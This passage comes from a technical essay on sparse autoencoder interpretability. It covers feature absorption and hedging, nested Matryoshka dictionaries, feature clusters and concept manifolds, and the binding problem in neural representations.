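We can derive the quarter. Let u now be the direction of the first property and v the direction of the second, which occurs only with the first. Suppose the feature's direction is u cos θ + v sin θ, that a fraction a of inputs contain u alone, and that a fraction b contain both. The angle with the lowest average squared error satisfies

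tan 2θ = 2b/a

In the experiment, a was 0.2 and b was 0.05, so θ was about 13 degrees and the direction contained 24% as much of v as of u. The angle is above zero if the two properties ever occur together. A higher sparsity penalty doesn't remove this mixing, because the second property never appears without the first and so never makes the feature fire on extra inputs.

A hedged feature contains a trace of the missing concept. In this example, it activates at about 0.97 when only the first property is present and at 1.20 when both are. Similarly, a broad London feature might fire slightly more strongly on Bexley, even if the dictionary has no Bexley feature. But if all 13 missing boroughs raised its activation by a similar amount, you couldn't tell from the activation which one was present.

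To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries on 250 million tokens and then continued training two copies of each, one with 64 extra features. If the existing features had been standing in for missing ones, their directions should shift along those of the new features. The team subtracted the shift along random directions to correct for chance. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but even those with 65,536 had some. In one case, the team added a single feature that came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed most along its direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

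Changing the size of a dictionary therefore exchanges one problem for the other. Larger dictionaries have more absorption, and smaller ones more hedging.

### Changing the encoder or the directions

Absorption needs different encoder and decoder vectors, so one remedy is to use the same vector for both, called "tying". In *Broken Latents*, a tied dictionary of eight features recovered the four independent properties and left its other features unused. Tied dictionaries with enough features also handled properties that implied one another. But the problem returned when the dictionary had only five features for 20 properties, and tied dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed signs of it. Like the five-feature dictionary, real dictionaries probably have fewer features than there are concepts to represent.

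Till proposed penalizing features with similar directions. One commenter tried a version of this on a dictionary of 8,192 features. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, but this doesn't show that the features were any closer to the model's own parts. Anders and colleagues found that such a penalty didn't help in their toy model. The merged features were at right angles or in opposite directions, just like the intended ones, so the penalty didn't favor either set.

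### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders address absorption more directly. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries of increasing size at once, each containing all the features of the smaller ones. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. If the smallest dictionary has a feature for "starts with S" but none for "short", the "starts with S" feature has to fire on "short", or that dictionary will reconstruct the word's activation badly.

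On SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had much less absorption, splitting and merging than other designs, with competitive reconstruction, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026). They were also best or nearly best at sparse probing, and their performance declined less as dictionary size increased. But Martin-Linares and Ling add that some features are still redundant or merged, and that training doesn't reliably find the same features each time.

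The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is also very narrow, which makes it prone to hedging. *Broken Latents* describes a single-feature dictionary trained on a broad property, two specific properties that imply it, and one unrelated property. The feature mixed the first three and left out the unrelated one. A Matryoshka SAE can therefore have a broad feature that fires on all the right cases but whose direction contains parts of the specific concepts.

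For a specific concept, hedging adds some of its direction to the broad feature's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two. They gave each nested dictionary a weight β in the reconstruction loss:

Σₘ βₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m features. In a toy model with one broad property and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary cancelled the two effects almost perfectly.

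On Gemma 2 2B, the team nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features. Giving each dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one, which left the smallest with a weight of about 0.32, produced the best results on several tests, including sparse probing. On the test with professions and gender, however, higher weights on the smaller dictionaries gave better scores, and the team couldn't fully explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every feature, because the right balance depends on how often each pair of concepts occurs together.

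Martin-Linares and Ling instead tried to find broad features worth keeping. After each of seven rounds of training, they selected the features in the smallest nested dictionary that mattered most to the model's next-word predictions. They then held those features' encoder vectors fixed and retrained everything else. The 197 features that were selected in both of the last two rounds became the core of new dictionaries.

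These dictionaries had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka ones and did better on RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing the others. But scores for automatic descriptions fell sharply at the lowest levels of activity. The main version also did not count core features towards the limit on active features, though a version that did showed similar trends.

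### Counting bits instead of activations

Another option is to replace the sparsity penalty with description length, the number of bits needed to record which features are active and how strongly. Naming one of nine coloured shapes takes log₂ 9 bits, or about 3.17, and naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes the same number, 2 log₂ 3. The four attributes with ten values each take 13.3 bits whether or not we merge them. When attributes are independent, merging doesn't reduce the bits needed to name the active features. If we also count the bits that describe the dictionary, a dictionary of 40 features takes far fewer bits than one of 10,000.

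Merging could still save bits when encoding strengths, because a merged feature needs one number and two separate features need two. This works only if the parts always occur in the same proportion, as they do in the first dataset Anders and colleagues used. When the strengths vary independently, one number can't represent both.

Absorption is harder to remove this way. The word "short" always starts with S, so once an efficient code has recorded the feature for "short", it needs no extra bits for the broad "starts with S" feature. A simpler code that encodes each active feature separately would still save bits by switching the broad feature off. Minimizing description length therefore removes the incentive for absorption only if the code accounts for how features depend on one another. These calculations assume ideal codes, which a network trained on such a loss might not find.

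### Dictionaries with the parts supplied

Researchers can also decide in advance what the parts are. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) does this for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model that generates images from written prompts. The researchers wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts such as blond hair, blue eyes and sitting in a car. Each concept had a block of ten numbers, all set to zero for prompts without that concept. They then trained the values in each block and a decoder that turned them into the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to generate an image.

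The researchers kept some combinations out of the training prompts, such as blond hair with blue eyes in certain scenes. When they replaced the brown-hair block with the blond-hair block in such a scene, the image model produced the missing combination. They inspected more than 50 images from hair-colour swaps, and the hair had changed correctly in all of them. Other parts of the image sometimes changed too, and the researchers note that hair colour may be an easy case.

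In this design, a block's values are the same in every prompt that contains the concept, so each concept adds one fixed vector, however many numbers its block contains. Without an encoder that adjusts the values to each prompt, a larger block can represent only what a single vector can, although El Harzli and colleagues suggest that larger blocks might separate concepts more finely.

The experiment shows that adding supplied parts can produce combinations missing from the dictionary's training data, but not that an ordinary dictionary would find those parts or that the image model divides scenes in the same way. The method also can't discover a concept that nobody listed, and the team hasn't trained an encoder to analyse unfamiliar prompts.

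### Why activations alone can't identify the parts

A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer receives only that layer's activations. If separate features and merged features can both reconstruct those activations, training favours the set with the lower loss, but the model may use the other set. For example, a later layer might need the flexibility of a unit for each coloured shape, as in Olah's local code. Whether the dictionary has merged or separate features is therefore weak evidence about which the model uses.

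But sparsity doesn't always favour merging. Suppose there are two independent sets of nine properties, and each input contains three from each set. With a separate feature for each property, there are 18 features, and six are active on each input. Merged features, one for each pair of properties across the two sets, would number 81, and 3 × 3 = 9 would be active if each fires whenever both of its properties are present. Training that minimises the number of active features should therefore produce the separate features.

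This result depends on how training measures sparsity. If all the properties have strength 1 and lie at right angles, the six separate features have an L1 penalty of 6. The nine merged features can rebuild the same input by each activating at √2/3, for a penalty of only 4.24. Three merged features could also rebuild it by splitting the six properties into pairs, but a standard encoder gives all nine the same score, so it can't select just three.

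Even when a dictionary finds the 18 separate features, the model could use the 81 merged ones because they make a later computation easier. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine how the rest of the network uses that layer's activations.

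## Do related features act as independent parts when they are active together?

A rule for Lisbon that requires both the "capital city" and "Portugal" features to be active assumes that each keeps its meaning when the other is present, so that the pair means "a capital city in Portugal". But two features can fire together because the text is ambiguous between two meanings, or because they cover neighbouring parts of a scale. A feature that fires on a word by itself may also switch off when another word modifies that word.

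### Clusters of features

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for features that fire on the same tokens more often than chance. They used dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features for GPT-2 Small, and others for Gemma 2 2B. If two features fire independently, on fractions pᵢ and pⱼ of tokens, they should fire together on a fraction pᵢpⱼ. Many pairs fired together less often than this, but some fired together more often.

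To find groups, they scored each pair of features by its Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They linked the features into a network and removed the weakest links until the largest connected group had at most 200 members. Most features ended up with no links, leaving only a small fraction in clusters. In larger dictionaries, the clusters were smaller and contained a smaller share of the features, although that share levelled off.

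Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring, because it suggests that people can interpret most features one at a time. They think a small dictionary might have to combine a "red" feature and a "circle" feature, where a larger one has room for a single "red circle" feature. The cut-off for removing links could differ between dictionaries, so the method may account for part of the trend in cluster size. But the average rate of joint activity, which doesn't depend on that cut-off, also fell as dictionaries grew.

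Useful conjunctions could be common even though there are few clusters. Jaccard similarity is high only when two features fire on mostly the same tokens, but a conjunction narrows things down most when its features usually fire without each other. In the earlier invented example, feature A fired on 10,000 tokens, B on 4,000, and both on 120. That is three times the 40 we would expect by chance, but the Jaccard similarity is only 120/13,880, or less than 0.01. "Capital city" and "Portugal" would probably have a similarly low score, so this method could easily remove the link between them.

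### Position in a URL

One cluster in a GPT-2 dictionary has five features that fire on short tokens in the random-looking string after "twitter.com/" in social-media links. Clarke and colleagues counted how far each single-character token was from the start of the string. Four of the features were active at different distances, and the fifth fired mostly on lower-case letters. When the researchers plotted the tokens by their activations on all five features, the tokens separated by position.

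If each of the four position features is active over one unbroken stretch of the string, their on-off patterns can distinguish at most eight positions. The plots cover eleven positions, so distinguishing them all would also require the features' activation strengths. Clarke and colleagues had not yet measured how accurately the features recover position. They also note that a larger dictionary might have a feature for each position, so the combination may come from the dictionary's size rather than from the model.

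Position and letter case are separate attributes, because a character in any position can be upper or lower case. "Near the start" and "near the end" are values of a single attribute, so they can't both apply to the same character. Of these two kinds of combination in the cluster, only position with case resembles "capital" with "Portugal".

A cluster of weekday features is a clearer example of features combining to represent separate attributes. Seven of its features each fire on one day of the week. An eighth fires alongside them when the token has no space in front of it, as in "Friday" at the start of a line. Together, a day feature and the eighth feature specify both the day and the missing space. But the eighth feature's strongest examples are mostly of the word "Tuesday", so on its own it looks like a second Tuesday feature, and a researcher who relied on that label would misread the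 combination.

### Uncertainty between readings

Another GPT-2 cluster has five features that fire on the word "how". Some are most active when "how" introduces a degree ("how difficult this issue is"), others when it introduces a manner ("how doctors can ethically use") or a question ("How did you guys meet?"). The features for one use account for most of the activity when the use is clear, but features for different uses share the activity in less clear cases, such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement.

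Clarke and colleagues suggest that the split may reflect the model's uncertainty. This is plausible because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its representation of "how" can't depend on the words that follow. Representing several possible uses of "how" at once could help the model predict the next word. One could test this by checking whether the balance between the features matches the probabilities the model gives to continuations of each kind.

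If this is right, joint activity here means that one description or the other applies, whereas a conjunction needs both to apply. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for the country of Georgia and another for the US state. Both could be active on the word "Georgia" without the text being about a place that is both. Similarly, features for "capital city" and "Portugal" might both be weakly active in a sentence that could be about Lisbon or Madrid.

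### Several features for one quantity

In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of features that fire on "of" in phrases about amounts. One feature fires on "some of" and another on "all of". Both are active on "many of" and "most of", and the balance shifts towards "all of" as the amount grows. "Most of" lies on a scale between the two labels rather than fitting both, and the relative strengths of the two features show roughly where.

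Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study this arrangement in general. They distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold, such as a circle for the days of the week:

- In capture, the same small group of features is active at every point, and their strengths give the position.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch, and few are active at once.
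- In dilution, many overlapping features cover the manifold, with more of them than its dimensions require.

In five types of dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructing a manifold well took many more features than the manifold has dimensions, which is a sign of dilution.

A calculation shows why a sparsity penalty favours tiling. Place n decoder directions of length 1 evenly around a circle of radius 1. Every point on the circle lies between two neighbouring directions, so those two features can rebuild it exactly. If the angle between neighbours is φ (in radians), the average sum of the two activation values is

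2 tan(φ/2) / φ

| Features around the circle | Arc on which each is active | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240° | 1.65 |
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 |
| 12 | 60° | 1.02 |
| 36 | 20° | 1.003 |

A perfect reconstruction needs only three features, the minimum possible because activation values can't be negative. Adding more lowers the sparsity penalty and makes each feature narrower, with most of the reduction in the penalty coming from the first dozen features.

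Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove more generally that the L1 penalty pushes training towards many narrow directions rather than a small set. The number of features needed also rises steeply with dimension. If only one feature can be active and the error must stay within 10% of the radius, a circle takes 32 features and an ordinary sphere takes at least about 400. In their experiments with a circle, a sphere and a helix, standard dictionaries of 256 features spread each shape over tens to hundreds of features. They propose a dictionary in which each unit is a group of directions, so that one unit can cover the whole shape.

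The features that represent a manifold can also form conjunctions. Bhalla and colleagues found that some features for calendar years fire once every ten years, following the last digit, while others carry information about the decade. A feature for years ending in 7 and a feature for the 1980s would together pick out 1987 without a dedicated feature, though Bhalla and colleagues treat the pattern as tiling. If each feature responded to only one last digit or one decade, twenty of them could specify every year in a century.

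Features can also divide up a topic that has no obvious scale. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude rate how relevant 160,000 short texts were to concepts such as brain science. The features that Templeton and colleagues had presented for these concepts were inactive in most of the relevant texts. Other features covered some of the gaps, such as one that fired close to the word "brain", where the main brain-science feature often didn't. A conjunction that uses a broad feature can therefore miss many cases that the feature's label appears to include.

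### Telling tiles from attributes

Olah, also writing in the *Circuits Updates*, suggests looking for values between the named ones. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the days form one continuous feature. Bhalla and colleagues found that moving Llama's activations gradually from one weekday towards the next changed its answers smoothly, which also fits a continuous feature.

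The useful test for a conjunction is whether each attribute can vary while the other stays the same, as when any colour can occur with any shape. Seven tiles around a circle combine less freely, because only the seven pairs of neighbours, out of 21 possible pairs, should be active together.

| Why the features fire together | What joint activity means | Which pairs occur |
|---|---|---|
| They represent separate attributes | Both descriptions apply | Any value of one attribute with any value of the other |
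| They tile one quantity | The value lies near both, often between them | Mostly neighbours |
| The text is ambiguous | One description applies, but it isn't clear which | Meanings that the context leaves open |

"Capital city" should therefore behave the same way on Lisbon, Madrid and Paris, while the active country feature changes. "Portugal" should stay active on both Lisbon and Porto. If either feature's activity depends heavily on the other attribute, the two are not acting as independent parts.

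Bhalla and colleagues also use the statistics of joint activity. Let sᵢ be 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't. They fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics, in which the probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j tend to fire together after controlling for all the others. In this framework, capture produces positive couplings, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture.

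If colours and shapes vary independently, the couplings between colour features and shape features should be zero. Two colour features that never fire together should have a strongly negative coupling. But real attributes are often related. "London" and "borough" might have a positive coupling just because people write about London boroughs. Capture would also produce a positive coupling, so the sign alone is not enough to identify a conjunction.

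In a small test on features for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings grouped features by concept much better than decoder similarity did. Features that cover opposite ends of a scale can have very different decoder directions, so clustering by direction can fail to group them together. Bhalla and colleagues still consider this kind of grouping unreliable, because many features respond to more than one thing.

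### Unions in toy data

If related features act as independent parts, adding a property to a concept should activate some new features and leave the old ones active. The set of features active for "yellow shovel" should then be close to the union of the sets for "yellow" and "shovel". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this prediction, first on artificial data and then on language models.

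In the artificial data, each property had its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others, and was present on 20% of inputs. The researchers trained ReLU dictionaries on sums of these directions. They then presented two properties separately and together, and compared the features active on the combined input with those active on either separate input. In spaces of 50 dimensions with 10 to 100 properties, recall, precision and Jaccard similarity mostly ranged from 0.8 to 1.0. In the smaller dictionaries, most errors were expected features that failed to fire.

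With up to 5,000 properties in 1,000 dimensions, very small dictionaries did badly, but scores rose sharply as the dictionaries grew. Some dictionaries did well even with fewer features than properties. The union also held in large enough dictionaries when the property directions came from a real dictionary for Gemma 3 270M.

The artificial data are an easy case because the properties occurred independently and always had the same strength. Independence makes absorption less likely, since absorption mainly arises when one property tends to imply another. So the test shows that an autoencoder can produce unions under favourable conditions, which makes a failure in real models more informative.

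### Adding adjectives to nouns

For the test on language models, Bolik and colleagues took 200 nouns, each with five adjectives for attributes such as colour, size or condition. They put the noun into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded which features were active on it. Then they added the adjectives one by one and recorded the features on the same noun each time. If A₀ is the active set for the noun alone and Aₖ is the set after k adjectives, the share of lost features is

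R = (number of features in A₀ but not in Aₖ) / (number of features in A₀)

A perfect union would give R = 0, but R was typically between 20% and 60%. For example, if 60 features were active on "shovel" alone and R was 40%, 24 of them would no longer be active on "shovel" in "yellow shovel". R increased with the number of adjectives and was generally higher in deeper layers, where adding a single adjective often deactivated about half of the features.

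The pattern was similar across eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B. The GPT-2 result is less informative because its TopK dictionaries fix the number of active features on each token, so every new feature has to displace an old one. This makes the union impossible unless the adjective adds no new features. The Gemma dictionaries don't fix this number, but they lost features too.

The first adjective usually had the largest effect. Bolik and colleagues suggest that it turns a bare noun into a noun phrase, and that later adjectives change the representation less. The active set also includes features that have little to do with the object. A feature for nouns that come directly after "a" should switch off in "a yellow shovel", which would count as a loss in R. Adding a word that doesn't describe the object, as in "This is really a shovel", would help show how much of the loss is unrelated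 to the adjective's meaning.

Some losses may be appropriate, because a perfect union would keep features that the adjective makes wrong. For example, if "shovel" weakly activates a feature for new tools in shops, that feature should switch off on "rusty shovel".

### Where the lost features had been

The team tested whether the lost features had been active earlier by applying the dictionary for the layer where each loss occurred to the activations of earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, few of the features lost in early layers had been active before. The share rose to about 60% in the middle layers and then fell. It was about 40% throughout Llama 3.1 8B and about 80% in Mistral 7B, although the team had dictionaries for only a few of Mistral's layers. In most Gemma dictionaries, the features had usually been active on the noun itself rather than only on another word.

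Bolik and colleagues take this to mean that the model still uses many of the lost features at some point in its computation. For example, an earlier layer might use a feature for hand tools that is no longer active in later layers. But these results don't show that the information was still available at the layer where the feature disappeared. A dictionary trained on one layer may also decode another layer's activations incorrectly.

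The team then examined each lost feature's pre-activation, wᵢ · x + cᵢ, which is the encoder's value before it sets small or negative values to zero. A strongly negative value would suggest that the adjective had pushed the activation away from what the feature detects. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost features that had been active earlier had values near zero on the noun, and only a few were clearly negative.

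For JumpReLU dictionaries, "near zero" covers a wide range, because the team used each feature's firing threshold as the limit on both sides of zero. A feature with a threshold of 5 would count as near zero at 4.9, when it has just missed firing, and also at −4.9. The Gemma result is therefore evidence against strong suppression, but it doesn't show how many features narrowly missed their threshold.

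In Mistral, by contrast, nearly all of these features had negative values. In GPT-2, few of them fell into either category, possibly because a TopK feature can have a clearly positive value and still drop out when other features have larger ones.

### Interference and absorption

Decoder directions overlap, so adding "yellow" could slightly weaken the activation's match with an unrelated feature and push that feature below its threshold. To test whether this interference could explain the losses, Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of decoder directions to the activations of bare nouns. They scaled each addition to the same length as the original activation and counted how many features became inactive.

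In some layers of the Gemma models, combinations with positive random amounts caused feature losses as large as those from real adjectives. But these losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, whereas losses from real adjectives generally increased with depth. Other models lost many features whether the random amounts were positive, negative or mixed. Since real adjectives caused similar losses in all the models, the researchers conclude that interference may contribute but doesn't explain the whole pattern.

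However, the simulation only roughly approximates the effect of an adjective. It combined up to 2,000 random directions, whereas "yellow" probably adds a few related ones. The mismatch with depth is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of random interference than against interference between features with related meanings.

Absorption could also cause losses, if a more specific feature replaced a general one once the adjective was present. Bolik and colleagues argue that Matryoshka dictionaries, which reduce absorption, should then have behaved differently from the others, but the trends were broadly similar. However, all the Matryoshka dictionaries were for Gemma 3 models and all the others were for different models, so a difference between the models could have hidden a lower loss from the Matryoshka design. Comparing both types of dictionary on the same layer of the same model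 would be a stronger test.

The lost features were also slightly harder to describe, as their automatic descriptions tended to score a little lower than those of features that stayed active. The difference was small compared with the variation between features, and the team treats it as weak evidence. Some lost features may reflect the surrounding context more than any property of the object.

### Human categories and typicality

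If active sets worked as lists of properties, things that people group together should have similar sets. Bolik and colleagues tested this with data that Shani and colleagues assembled from 1970s psychology experiments. The data list members of categories such as birds, with ratings of how typical each member is. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

They grouped the words by the Jaccard similarity between their active sets, then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For comparison, they did the same with cosine similarity between the model's original activations. The table gives the score at the best layer, with the range across dictionaries.

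| Model | Original activations | Active sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.379–0.463 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.271–0.444 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.217–0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.295–0.297 |

The active sets captured some of the human categories but usually did no better than the original activations. To test typicality, the team ranked the members of each category by how similar their active sets were to that of the category's name. These rankings barely correlated with the human ratings. Rankings from the original activations did about as badly, so the dictionary can't be the only cause. The active-set rankings agreed much better with rankings from the original activations at the same layer than with the human ratings.

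Jaccard similarity may also hide important properties because it gives every feature equal weight. Suppose "robin" and "bird" each activate 60 features and share 20 of them. Their similarity is 20/100, or 0.20. If they shared 21 of the 60, and the extra one was a feature for typical birds, their similarity would be 21/99, or 0.21. A few features could therefore track typicality well even if Jaccard similarity correlates only weakly with it.

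### What the remaining features can identify

The adjective experiment is strong evidence that the set of active features does not simply grow as a description becomes more specific. It is much weaker evidence that the dictionary no longer identifies the object, because R counts every feature equally, however strongly it fires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "shovel" activates ten features at 10 and fifty at 1, all at right angles to each other. If 24 of the weak features drop out, R is 40%, but the reconstruction loses only about 2% of its squared length.

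The remaining features might also be enough to recognise the noun. If "yellow shovel" keeps 36 of the 60 features for "shovel", and "rake" shares only 20 of them, the phrase still overlaps more with "shovel" than "rake" does. A rule that adds up evidence from many features could still work after such losses, but a strict conjunction fails if any of its features is missing. If each feature has a 60% chance of surviving and the losses are independent, a conjunction of two features survives 36% of the time and a conjunction of three 22%. Losses concentrated among weak or irrelevant features would do less damage, but R doesn't show which features the rule would need.

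The measure also covers only the noun's position. The word "yellow" has its own activation vector, and the model can draw on both words when it processes later ones. The colour might therefore be available even if no colour feature is active on "shovel". R also leaves out half of the union prediction, because it counts the features the noun loses but not the adjective features that appear.

To test identification directly, researchers could train a sparse probe to recognise each of the 200 nouns from a few features, using varied sentences without adjectives, and then test it on phrases such as "old yellow shovel". If the probe still worked, adding adjectives would not have disrupted the features it needs. If it failed, a probe on the full reconstruction x̂ would show whether the information was still there. The equivalent test for Lisbon would check whether a rule learned from "Lisbon" alone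 still works on "sunny Lisbon" and "the old centre of Lisbon".

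## When is a combined concept more than a list of its parts?

A list of active features shows which properties are present but not which ones belong together. Even if "yellow shovel" kept every feature of "yellow" and every feature of "shovel", the list could still leave it unclear which object is yellow in a text that also mentions a green bucket. Some combined concepts, such as company names, also have a meaning that nobody could work out from the parts.

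### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a scene by adding up one vector for each colour and each shape in it. "Red circle and blue square" becomes

(red + circle) + (blue + square)

and "blue circle and red square" becomes

(blue + circle) + (red + square)

The two totals are equal, so a network that stored only the total could not distinguish the scenes, and neither could a dictionary trained on that network's activations. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with words. If a sentence's vector is just the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector.

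The same ambiguity can produce false matches for a conjunction of features. Suppose a single vector summarises the sentence "She flew from Madrid to Porto". The "capital city" feature is active because of Madrid and the "Portugal" feature because of Porto, so the rule for Lisbon, which requires both features, matches a sentence that doesn't mention Lisbon.

This is less of a problem when each object has its own vector, as "Madrid" and "Porto" do in a language model. But the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence can carry much of the sentence's content.

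*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in DINOv2-Large, an image model that produces one summary vector for a picture and a separate vector for each patch. Each picture contained 18 coloured shapes, drawn from six of eight colours and six of eight shapes. A conjunction of colour and shape, which counts an object as present whenever its colour and its shape both appear somewhere in the picture, accepts 36 objects, of which 18 are there. It is therefore right about 46 of the 64 possible objects, the same number as always answering no.

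They defined binding information as

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where O is the list of objects present, Z is the model's representation, and H measures uncertainty in bits. They estimated H(O | Z) by training probes to identify the objects. The table gives the share of the uncertainty that each probe removed, beyond what follows from knowing which colours and shapes are in the picture.

| Probe | What it reads | Share of uncertainty removed |
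|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary vector | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | Summary vector | 37.9% |
| Deep network | Summary vector | 42.4% |
| Attention with a quadratic step | All patch vectors | 94.1% |

A weighted sum of the summary vector's numbers gives almost no information about which colour goes with which shape. A quadratic probe does much better because it can multiply numbers together. It kept most of its success when Huang and colleagues restricted it to multiplying a colour score by a shape score, using the same score for every object of a given colour or shape. So the summary vector contains some information about pairs that a weighted sum can't extract. Sparse autoencoder features could in principle recover some of it because they pass through a ReLU or a threshold, but this experiment used only probes. It also doesn't establish whether the image model uses the information.

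### Three ways to keep the pairs apart

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network might solve the binding problem and discusses how each would affect a feature dictionary.

One is to transform each vector according to its role. If the matrix A marks the first object and B marks the second, the first scene becomes

A(red + circle) + B(blue + square)

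This sum differs from the other scene's because A·red and B·red are different vectors. A dictionary trained on such sums would probably learn a feature for each, and Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. With m concepts and two roles, there would be 2m features. A conjunction could then work if it used the "red" and "square" features for the same role. But an automatic labeller might well label both features "red", and a rule written in terms of the labels would lose the binding again.

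Another solution, which Smolensky proposed in 1990, is the tensor product. For two vectors, this is a table of every number in one multiplied by every number in the other. If red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), circle is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), adding the tables for the two objects in each scene gives these entries:

| Scene | Red × circle | Red × square | Blue × circle | Blue × square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
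| Red circle and blue square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle and red square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A later layer can also undo the combination. Multiplying the first scene's table by the vector for "circle" gives

(red ⊗ circle + blue ⊗ square) · circle = red

because the circle vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the square vector. The drawback is size. Two vectors of 768 numbers have a tensor product of 589,824 numbers, so a network would have to compress it.

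A tensor product of two sets of m concepts gives each of the m² possible pairs its own direction. Many pairs would be too rare for a dictionary to learn. If "inspiring" and "architecture" each occurred independently on one token in 10,000, the pair would occur on one in 100 million, well below the frequency at which concepts began to have features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Common pairs could still have features. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that Bricken and colleagues found no general feature for English prepositions, but did find separate features for prepositions in scientific contexts and in discussions of poetry.

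A network can also link properties with tags instead of combining their vectors. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence that language models do this. If the tokens "red" and "circle" carry similar tags, the model treats them as describing the same object. The tags only have to differ between objects in the same text, so they could be effectively random from one text to the next. A dictionary would then have no recurring direction to learn. Its features could represent "red" and "circle" correctly while the link between them remained in the reconstruction error.

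### Evidence from sentences

Wattenberg and Viégas present most of this as conjecture, but McCoy and colleagues have since tested tensor products in seven language models. They fitted an equation that assigns a vector to each word and to each grammatical position, combines each word's vector with its position's vector using a tensor product, adds up the results, and applies a linear transformation to the total. When they replaced a model's own representation with the equation's output, the model's behaviour changed little. They could also edit the equation to change the sentence it represented. For example, after they moved "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

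A related paper, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026), examines a simple case, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" with 77 occupations and five verbs. The equation explained over 60% of the variance at the full stop in each of three language models, and over 90% in three embedding models.

In this template, each word in each position adds one fixed vector, so a dictionary could represent all 29,645 sentences with only 159 features: 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs. Reconstruction alone therefore can't distinguish the tensor account from one in which "chef as subject" and "chef as object" are unrelated features. McCoy and colleagues provide better evidence by fitting the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject. The equation still worked when "scientist" was the subject, which should only happen if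 the model represents words in different positions systematically.

In these experiments, the researchers mostly chose the words and positions themselves. A sparse autoencoder is trained without that guidance, and its objective doesn't require it to group the two chef features.

### When the meaning does not follow from the parts

Binding specifies which parts go together, but it may not give the meaning of the whole. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "Starbucks". Separate features for stars and coffee may both be active on the name, but "star plus coffee" doesn't describe a chain of coffee shops. The paper argues that an ordinary dictionary must either have a dedicated Starbucks feature or use the two broad features, which can't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both stars and coffee.

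The broad features that represent a name don't have to come from its spelling. Features for coffee, American companies, shops and Seattle would describe Starbucks much better than "star" does, and together they might specify it. "Star" and "coffee" together could also identify the name in practice if few other tokens activated both features. That would be enough to recognise the word, but the reconstruction would still lack whatever else the model represents about the company.

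### A decoder that multiplies features

PolySAE, the method in the paper, keeps the ordinary encoder, so each feature still responds to one direction in the activation. Its decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + Σᵢ≤ⱼ fᵢ fⱼ pᵢⱼ + Σᵢ≤ⱼ≤ₖ fᵢ fⱼ fₖ tᵢⱼₖ

Each pair of features has a vector pᵢⱼ, and each triple has a vector tᵢⱼₖ. If "star" activates at 2 and "coffee" at 3, an ordinary decoder adds 2 times the star direction and 3 times the coffee direction. PolySAE also adds 6 (2 × 3) times the pair's vector, which can point in a different direction from both. If either feature is inactive, the pair's term is zero.

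Storing a separate vector of 768 numbers for each pair of 16,384 features would take about 100 billion numbers, so PolySAE uses a compressed, low-rank form. For GPT-2 Small, it first reduces all the activation values to 64 weighted sums,

sᵣ = Σᵢ uᵢᵣ fᵢ

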